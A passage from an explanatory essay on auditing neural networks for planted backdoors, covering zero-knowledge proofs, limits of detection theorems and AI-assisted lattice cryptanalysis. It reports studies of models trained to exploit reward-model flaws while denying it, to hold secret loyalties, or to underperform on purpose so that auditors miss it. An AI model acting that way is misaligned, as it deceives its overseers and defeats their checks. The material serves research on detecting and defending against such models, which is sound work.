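The protocol in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) also hides the bank's input from the firm, by having the two parties run CROWN jointly on encrypted data. This takes between 0.1 and 200 seconds. However, Zhong and colleagues point out that the protocol assumes the firm follows the rules, so it doesn't stop a firm from cheating.

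PANDA reveals the network's architecture. *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs that also hide the architecture, for networks with up to a billion weights. An auditor looking for backdoors should be wary of hidden architectures, because inspecting the architecture is one way to notice a signature check.

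### Commit first, then answer questions

ZkAudit, a 2024 system by Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, lets outsiders ask a wider range of questions. The firm publishes commitments to its data and weights, along with a proof of training. An auditor can then ask the firm to compute any function of the data and weights, such as one that checks whether the data includes a particular copyrighted picture. The firm does this privately and returns the answer with a proof. The researchers demonstrated the system on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, with little or no loss of accuracy.

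A private test of the weights can't detect a backdoor that is undetectable to someone who can read them, because an auditor with the data and weights could run any efficient test that they could request privately.

It also matters whether the bank draws its test examples before or after the firm commits to its weights. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, attacked private audits that certify a model's behaviour on a fixed dataset. They engineered the training data to produce a model that was certified as over 99% accurate on the audit data but was right on less than 30% of fresh examples from the same population. The zero-knowledge proofs were sound. A few fresh examples drawn after the commitment would expose the fraud, as with the spoofed models of Moitra and colleagues. Luck and colleagues propose stronger security definitions and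 a general protocol that meets them.

### Tying each answer to the audited model

A bank that has the audited weights can compare their hash with the hash of the model it runs. But if the firm runs the model on its own servers, it could pass the audit with one model and use another for customers. Allen and colleagues note that companies have been suspected of running a different program from the one they claim.

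A proof of inference prevents this. The audit certificate refers to the firm's published commitment, and every later answer comes with a proof that the committed weights produced it from the given input. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes such a system for DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion weights. Like Kaizen, the system keeps the final proof small by recursively merging proofs for small pieces of each matrix product.

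These proofs ensure that whatever the audit established about the committed model also applies to the model customers use. They don't detect backdoors. When a trigger activates a backdoor, the model still computes its answer correctly from its weights, so the proof is valid.

Proving a run of a large model is still slow but is getting faster. Chen, Tang and Kang (2025) report in *ZKTorch* that general-purpose systems could take hundreds of hours to prove a single run of the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2. ZKTorch breaks a model into standard operations, proves each with a specialised protocol, and merges the proofs in parallel. It is up to six times faster than a general-purpose system and supports 61 kinds of layer, enough for every model in a standard industry test suite for small devices.

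noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a commentary from August 2026, quotes a figure of 150 seconds per token on one processor core for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. At that rate, proving a 500-token answer would take about 21 hours. At the rate Attestable reports for its larger model on an H100, it would take about nine seconds. noze adds that Attestable calls its figures alpha results, and that its system currently rounds the numbers in matrix products to integers and handles at most 16,000 tokens at once.

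Some of the remaining proving work is unnecessary. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* that up to 48.7% of the constraints in the proofs they examined follow from the others. Removing them cut proving time by a third on average and by 73% in the best case.

But removing too many checks lets the firm forge proofs. Suppose a proof requires x + y = 10, with both numbers between 0 and 10. An engineer can safely remove either range check, because the equation and the other range check imply it. If the engineer removes both, the firm can use x = 500 and y = −490. Xue and colleagues' program therefore removes a check only if the remaining ones still imply it.

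### Checking accuracy with less data than learning needs

A bank may also want to know whether a model is close to the best of its kind. The bank can easily measure the model's error, but whether a 10% error is good depends on what other models could achieve. In 2021, Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff asked whether an untrusted firm could prove near-optimality to a bank that has too little data to train its own model.

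For some tasks, verifying a model takes less data than learning it. Suppose a lender has d branches, and each should approve loans up to its own limit. Learning all the limits takes a number of repayment records roughly proportional to d, while verifying them takes a number roughly proportional to √d. With 10,000 branches, d is 100 times √d. The lender also needs more records for a more precise answer.

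The firm first sets each branch's limit so that loans below it that defaulted are as common as loans above it that customers would have repaid. Suppose each kind of mistake makes up 3% of the branch's records, for a total error of 6%. A higher limit would still approve all those defaults, and a lower one would still refuse all those good loans, so every limit errs on at least 3% of the records. The firm's limit therefore has at most twice the error of the best one.

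The bank now only has to check the firm's table of percentages, which it can do without estimating every entry. It can draw records at random and count how often two fall into the same entry, because a population that differs noticeably from the table produces a different pattern of matches. Statisticians have shown that tests of this kind need a number of records proportional to only the square root of the number of entries.

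Goldwasser and her three co-authors give another protocol for rules that are sums of a few parities, when inputs are uniformly random. Finding the important parities seems to require labels for chosen inputs, which the firm can get but the bank can't. The bank asks the firm for these labels and mixes in random inputs whose labels it already knows. The firm can't tell which inputs those are, so if it lies often, the bank is likely to catch it.

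For other classes of rule, verification provably needs nearly as many examples as learning. These guarantees all concern average error, so a near-optimal model can still have a rare trigger.

### Models that prove each answer

For some tasks, the bank doesn't need to trust the model. In 2024, Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum trained models to prove each answer to a simple checking program, which accepts or rejects the proof. No model, even one with a backdoor, can get a wrong answer accepted on any input, except with a small probability if the checker makes random choices.

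The test task was finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 252 and 198, the model outputs the answer 18 along with the coefficients 4 and −5. The checker confirms that 18 divides both 252 and 198 and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. This equation implies that any number dividing both 252 and 198 also divides 18, so no larger common divisor exists. If the model answered 6 instead, no pair of integer coefficients would pass the check, because any sum of multiples of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18.

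A small language model trained on examples of accepted proofs proved its answers about 60% of the time. When the training examples also showed the intermediate steps of the calculation, this rose to about 97%. The checker rejects the remaining answers, which might be right or wrong, so the user loses some answers but isn't misled.

The method requires a precise definition of a correct answer and a feasible way to prove that an answer meets it. Solving equations, scheduling under fixed rules and writing mathematical proofs for a proof checker all qualify. Interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, but producing them may take far too much computation.

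Predicting whether an applicant will repay a loan doesn't qualify, because nobody can prove the answer on the day of the decision. The bank could still use the method for part of the job, such as proving that the model applied written lending rules to an applicant's verified income and debts. A backdoored model could fail to produce a proof for chosen applicants, or give whichever correct answer its maker prefers when there are several. The bank can have a person decide whenever a proof is missing, and can write rules that allow only one correct answer.

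## How far the theorems apply to today's large models

The theorems assume that the training procedure is known, that an attacker acts deliberately, that the network is sufficiently large and that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Large language models fit these assumptions less easily than a loan classifier, for which a bank and a firm can write down the exact training procedure.

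### No honest distribution to compare with

A proof that a backdoor is undetectable has to state how honest models are distributed. For a random first layer this is easy, because the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution. Nobody can write down the distribution for a trained language model. Its final weights depend on trillions of words of text, several stages of training, and engineers' decisions during training, such as returning to an earlier checkpoint when the loss jumps.

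Sampling honest training runs doesn't help much either. Training a model with 400 billion weights was estimated earlier to cost $80 million, so 100 runs would cost $8 billion, and 100 samples would give little information about the joint distribution of 400 billion weights.

This is a problem for the auditor as well as for anyone trying to prove that a backdoor is undetectable. In the certifier inequality, c − s ≤ ε, c is the probability that the certifier accepts an honest model. If only one model of a kind exists, the auditor can't measure c, and so can't tell how often the certifier would reject an honest model. The lack of an impossibility theorem for language models is therefore not evidence that auditors can find backdoors in them.

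*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* gets around the problem and extends the proofs to pre-trained image classifiers by comparing backdoored weights with trained weights that have random noise added, rather than with honestly trained weights. The paper's justification is that the noise doesn't change the classifier's answers, so a fair detector should not reject the noisy version. But a bank could be stricter and require the firm to deliver the weights exactly as training left them, treating added noise as a breach of contract. The proof doesn't establish whether an auditor could recognise the noise.

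The proven construction for language models is by Kalavasis and colleagues. It requires honest firms to obfuscate their models too, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe it as far from practical.

The reference problem is much smaller if the firm only fine-tunes a public model. The agreed procedure then starts from known weights and may take hours instead of months, so an auditor can realistically repeat it. Repeating it gives the bank an honest distribution for the fine-tuning step, but does not show what the public model already contained.

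### Behaviour that nobody planted

A harmful behaviour could also arise in training without anyone intending it. The definition of an undetectable backdoor does not apply to this case, because the flawed models are themselves products of honest training. The auditor has to distinguish good results of honest training from bad ones, and how hard this is depends on what kinds of bad model gradient descent tends to produce.

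One of the theorems does cover honest training, because the near-collisions that Bogdanov and colleagues study also exist in untampered networks. These networks can therefore contain faults that are as hard to find as planted ones. But such a fault does little harm, because a fraudster can't find it either and nobody will find it by accident. In the earlier example with 10,000 inputs, about 10²⁰ of the 10³⁰¹⁰ possible sign patterns almost balance every row, so a random pattern does so with probability around 10⁻²⁹⁹⁰.

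No one holds a secret key that triggers an unplanned behaviour, so to do damage, its trigger has to occur in ordinary use but not in the auditor's tests. For example, a model might behave well until it has access to real bank accounts. An auditor can guess at such triggers and try to imitate them, but making the imitation convincing is difficult, and that difficulty isn't cryptographic.

A cryptographic version is conceivable, in which the trigger is the two prime factors of a particular 617-digit number. The model could check the factors with one multiplication, but an auditor who found this rule in the weights still couldn't produce them. Gradient descent would build such a rule only if something in the training rewarded it, and Kaneko's argument shows that labelled examples alone can't teach a trigger rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. The argument doesn't cover a model that has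 already learned some number theory and derives the rule itself. No theorem rules this out, but there is no well-known example of it.

The distinction between planted and unplanned behaviour also weakens if a developer trains against its own audits. Suppose the developer audits a model, trains it to remove whatever the audit found, and repeats this until the audit finds nothing. Training may have removed the behaviour, or only the signs that this audit checks for. Even if nobody intends to deceive, the repeated feedback selects for models that pass the audit, much as a dishonest firm would.

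### Audits of models with a known secret

Researchers can measure how well auditors do by training a hidden objective into a model and asking other people to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a language model they had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model had learned about these supposed flaws from synthetic documents, and it denied having the objective when asked. Four teams who didn't know the objective had three days to investigate. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

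That experiment was small, and access to the training data made the flaws easier to find because the data included documents describing them. A dishonest firm would leave such documents out of whatever it gave the bank.

A successor study, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), released a larger set of 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. Asking a model directly doesn't reveal its behaviour. The auditor is an AI agent with a configurable set of tools, and the most effective ones use other models to write varied prompts for the model being audited. Submitting inputs therefore worked well here, although it can't find a signature trigger.

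Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour. Models that learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and better training against confessing made audits harder still. These results suggest that Anthropic's first experiment, which used synthetic documents, was a relatively easy test.

Auditors have also failed with access to a model's internals. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team fine-tuned several models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and another team couldn't reliably identify those models. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the underperforming models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the others too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

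The successes are consistent with the theorems, which concern particular ways of hiding a mechanism. In these experiments, the models' behaviour was instead hidden by ordinary fine-tuning, without a secret key, and prompts that an auditor could think of revealed it. The experiments estimate s in the certifier inequality for trainers who use these methods, but s can be very different for a trainer who uses a cryptographic construction.

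For the same reason, the experiments are still useful despite the theorems. Most people who might tamper with a model aren't cryptographers, so an audit that catches fine-tuned behaviour is worth having, but it can't serve as a certificate. The record of backdoor defences for simpler models also calls for caution. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on such defences. Over 73% of the defences had been tried on the small-image datasets MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used the more demanding ImageNet. Researchers almost never tested a defence against an attacker who knew about it. In over 3,000 experiments of their own, Abad and colleagues found that a defence's effectiveness varied substantially with the dataset, the network and the attack.

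### Lattices after a year of AI cryptanalysis

The theorems assume that certain problems are hard, and in 2026 AI systems began finding new attacks on some of the problems that cryptographers rely on. Whether an attack affects the backdoor theorems depends on which problem it targets.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, working with one researcher who wasn't a lattice specialist. The attack uses a previously unexploited symmetry of HAWK's lattice. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, it cuts the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. At one nanosecond per step, the time would fall from 585 years to under five minutes.

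The attack still takes exponential time, so doubling the size of HAWK's keys could restore its security. The attack also works only on HAWK, whose security depends on the hardness of the lattice isomorphism problem. This is the problem of deciding whether two descriptions give the same lattice up to a rotation, and none of the backdoor constructions uses it.

A result that Anthropic published on November 30 comes closer. It concerns structured lattices, in which a short list of numbers determines a whole block of equations. The first equation in the earlier LWE example had coefficients 14, 15, 5 and 2. In a structured version, the next equation would move the last coefficient to the front and change its sign, giving −2, 14, 15 and 5, and later equations would follow the same pattern. The US post-quantum standards use structured lattices because they save storage. The result is a quantum algorithm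 that solves some versions of LWE with this structure in quasi-polynomial time, meaning roughly n to the power log n when the number of blocks is fixed.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, some of whom had seen the results two weeks earlier, points out that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, with or without a quantum computer. Some of Anthropic's other findings strengthen the theory behind these lattices. The group counts this as meaningful evidence that unstructured systems are secure. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) also says that the research doesn't weaken unstructured lattices. Goldwasser co-authored the 2022 work on undetectable backdoors and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

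The lattice backdoors are unstructured, because their proofs start from problems about arbitrary lattices and their weights must look like independent random numbers. If a firm built the first layer from shifted copies of one row, it would save some storage, but anyone inspecting the weights would quickly see the pattern. Attacks that exploit structure therefore don't apply to these constructions.

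On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said jointly that the weaknesses don't affect the new US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They named no algorithms, so outsiders can't tell which older schemes are affected. A dishonest trainer could follow the general advice and switch to a post-quantum signature.

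None of this shows that lattice problems are hard. Bogdanov and colleagues wrote earlier in the year that neural networks had not compromised any standardised cryptographic primitive and weren't expected to, but that forecast now looks wrong. A search that finds nothing is more reassuring the harder people have searched, so CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they could not break, and how much effort they put into each attempt.

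The variance-spike backdoor and the extension to pre-trained image classifiers depend on a different kind of assumption, the hardness of planted clique. Researchers have studied this problem for decades, but no deployed encryption standard relies on it, so it hasn't had the scrutiny of a standards competition. A quasi-polynomial attack has also been known from the start. A random network of n people contains no clique much larger than 2 log₂ n, so an attacker can check every group slightly larger than that until finding part of the planted clique. For 1,000 people this means more than 10⁴¹ groups, so the attack is impractical, but the problem is easier in principle than lattice problems seem to be.

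The obfuscation results are the most vulnerable, because the 2021 construction of iO fails if any of its four assumptions is false. Researchers have since published other constructions, so breaking one of the four assumptions wouldn't necessarily rule out iO.

### What a broken assumption would give the auditor

The reductions behind these theorems turn a detector into an attack on a hard problem. If someone solved that problem, the proof of undetectability would no longer hold, but the auditor would still need to construct a detector, because the reductions don't provide a way to get one from an attack.

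| Backdoor | Assumption | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check, against queries | One-way functions exist | The auditor could forge signatures and so produce triggers |
| Cosine features | CLWE is hard | The tampered weights might become recognisable |
| Sign patterns | Lattice problems are hard | Outsiders might match the key holder, but the tampering stays statistically hidden |
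| Variance spike | Planted clique is hard | The tampered weights might become recognisable |
| Obfuscated network | iO and one-way functions exist | The auditor might be able to analyse the circuit |

In the sign-pattern case, a break would help fraudsters too. It would let everybody find near-collisions, in honest networks as well as tampered ones.

The signature backdoor requires the weakest assumption, that one-way functions exist. Russell Impagliazzo gave the name "Minicrypt" to a hypothetical world in which one-way functions exist but public-key encryption doesn't. In a comment that Willison (2026) posted after the HAWK attack, the cryptographer Matthew Green mentions this world as one of the few in which AI cryptanalysis would be bad news for the move to post-quantum standards. LWE would be easy in Minicrypt, because its hardness would make public-key encryption possible. Signatures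 would still be secure, so an auditor limited to queries would be no better off than today.

Breaking a single signature scheme would help with models already delivered. The firm has to choose its scheme when it builds the backdoor, so a bank that keeps the weights can try each new attack as it appears. If the scheme is broken ten years later, an auditor who has noticed the signature check can forge a trigger and demonstrate the fraud. That possibility may deter a firm that expects to still be in business then, but the loans will have been paid out long before the fraud can be shown.

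### Large enough n

The new lattice attack is an extreme case of a result that holds for large enough n but has little bearing on the sizes in use. CIRG estimates that using it to break even the smallest versions of the current US standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack gains its advantage at extremely large degrees (the degree is the size of each structured block), while the standards use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024.

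OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 is even further from practice. The hypothesis held that logic puzzles of the kind a ReLU network can encode take time exponential in the number of variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables, which includes every puzzle that fits in a computer's memory. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), an exposition written largely by ChatGPT, applies the method to structured LWE and finds no realistic size at which it would beat existing attacks. The backdoor theorems don't assume the hypothesis, and the attacks derived from OpenAI's method still take far more than polynomial time.

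The same caution applies to the impossibility theorems, this time to the auditor's benefit. Suppose a lattice problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps to solve, and a proof converts any detector into a lattice attack that takes n⁷ times as long (the exponent is invented for illustration). With n = 1,000, the proof guarantees only that detection takes at least 2¹²⁸/10²¹ steps, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁷. At a billion steps a second, 4,000 machines would need about a day. The backdoor might be much harder to detect than that, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

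To make a claim about a network of a given size, a researcher has to estimate how much security is lost in the proof and how strong the best known attack is, as designers of encryption standards do. This is fairly easy for the signature backdoor because the signature scheme has published key sizes. It is much less settled for backdoors in the weights. The Fashion-MNIST network, for example, was too small for the sign-pattern theorem to guarantee anything useful to the key holder.

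### Who trained the model

Bogdanov and colleagues argue that a few companies train models for everyone else, and that a trainer can have a power over a model that its users can neither match nor detect. On this reading, anyone who takes a model from a party they don't trust should assume the risk is there, whatever an inspection finds. Nobody has proved that trainers have this power over the models people mostly use, but a buyer who wants a guarantee needs a proof that no backdoor exists. If an auditor can only query the model, though, the signature theorem already applies, since a long prompt has room for a signature.

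*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* concludes that researchers should put more effort into neutralising backdoors without finding them. That follows if attackers are as capable as the theorems allow. But the mitigation methods with proofs work for uniformly distributed inputs and simple functions, and written language doesn't meet those conditions. For a language model, the practical way to neutralise a backdoor is to limit the damage it can do. If a bank's AI agent can propose payments but a person must approve each one, a backdoor in the agent can't move money by itself. This protects the bank only when the person can recognise a bad payment, so it helps little if the bank bought the model because it judges payments better than its staff do.

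The results arguably have little bearing on ordinary training. A developer that trains its own model, with its own staff and data, is mainly worried about behaviour nobody planted, and the theorems neither predict such behaviour nor show that it would be hard to find. For that developer, the experiments with hidden objectives are more informative than the cryptography. It still has to consider an employee who alters the weights or the training code. Against that employee, it is in the same position as the bank, except that it has the training records and can rerun suspicious steps.
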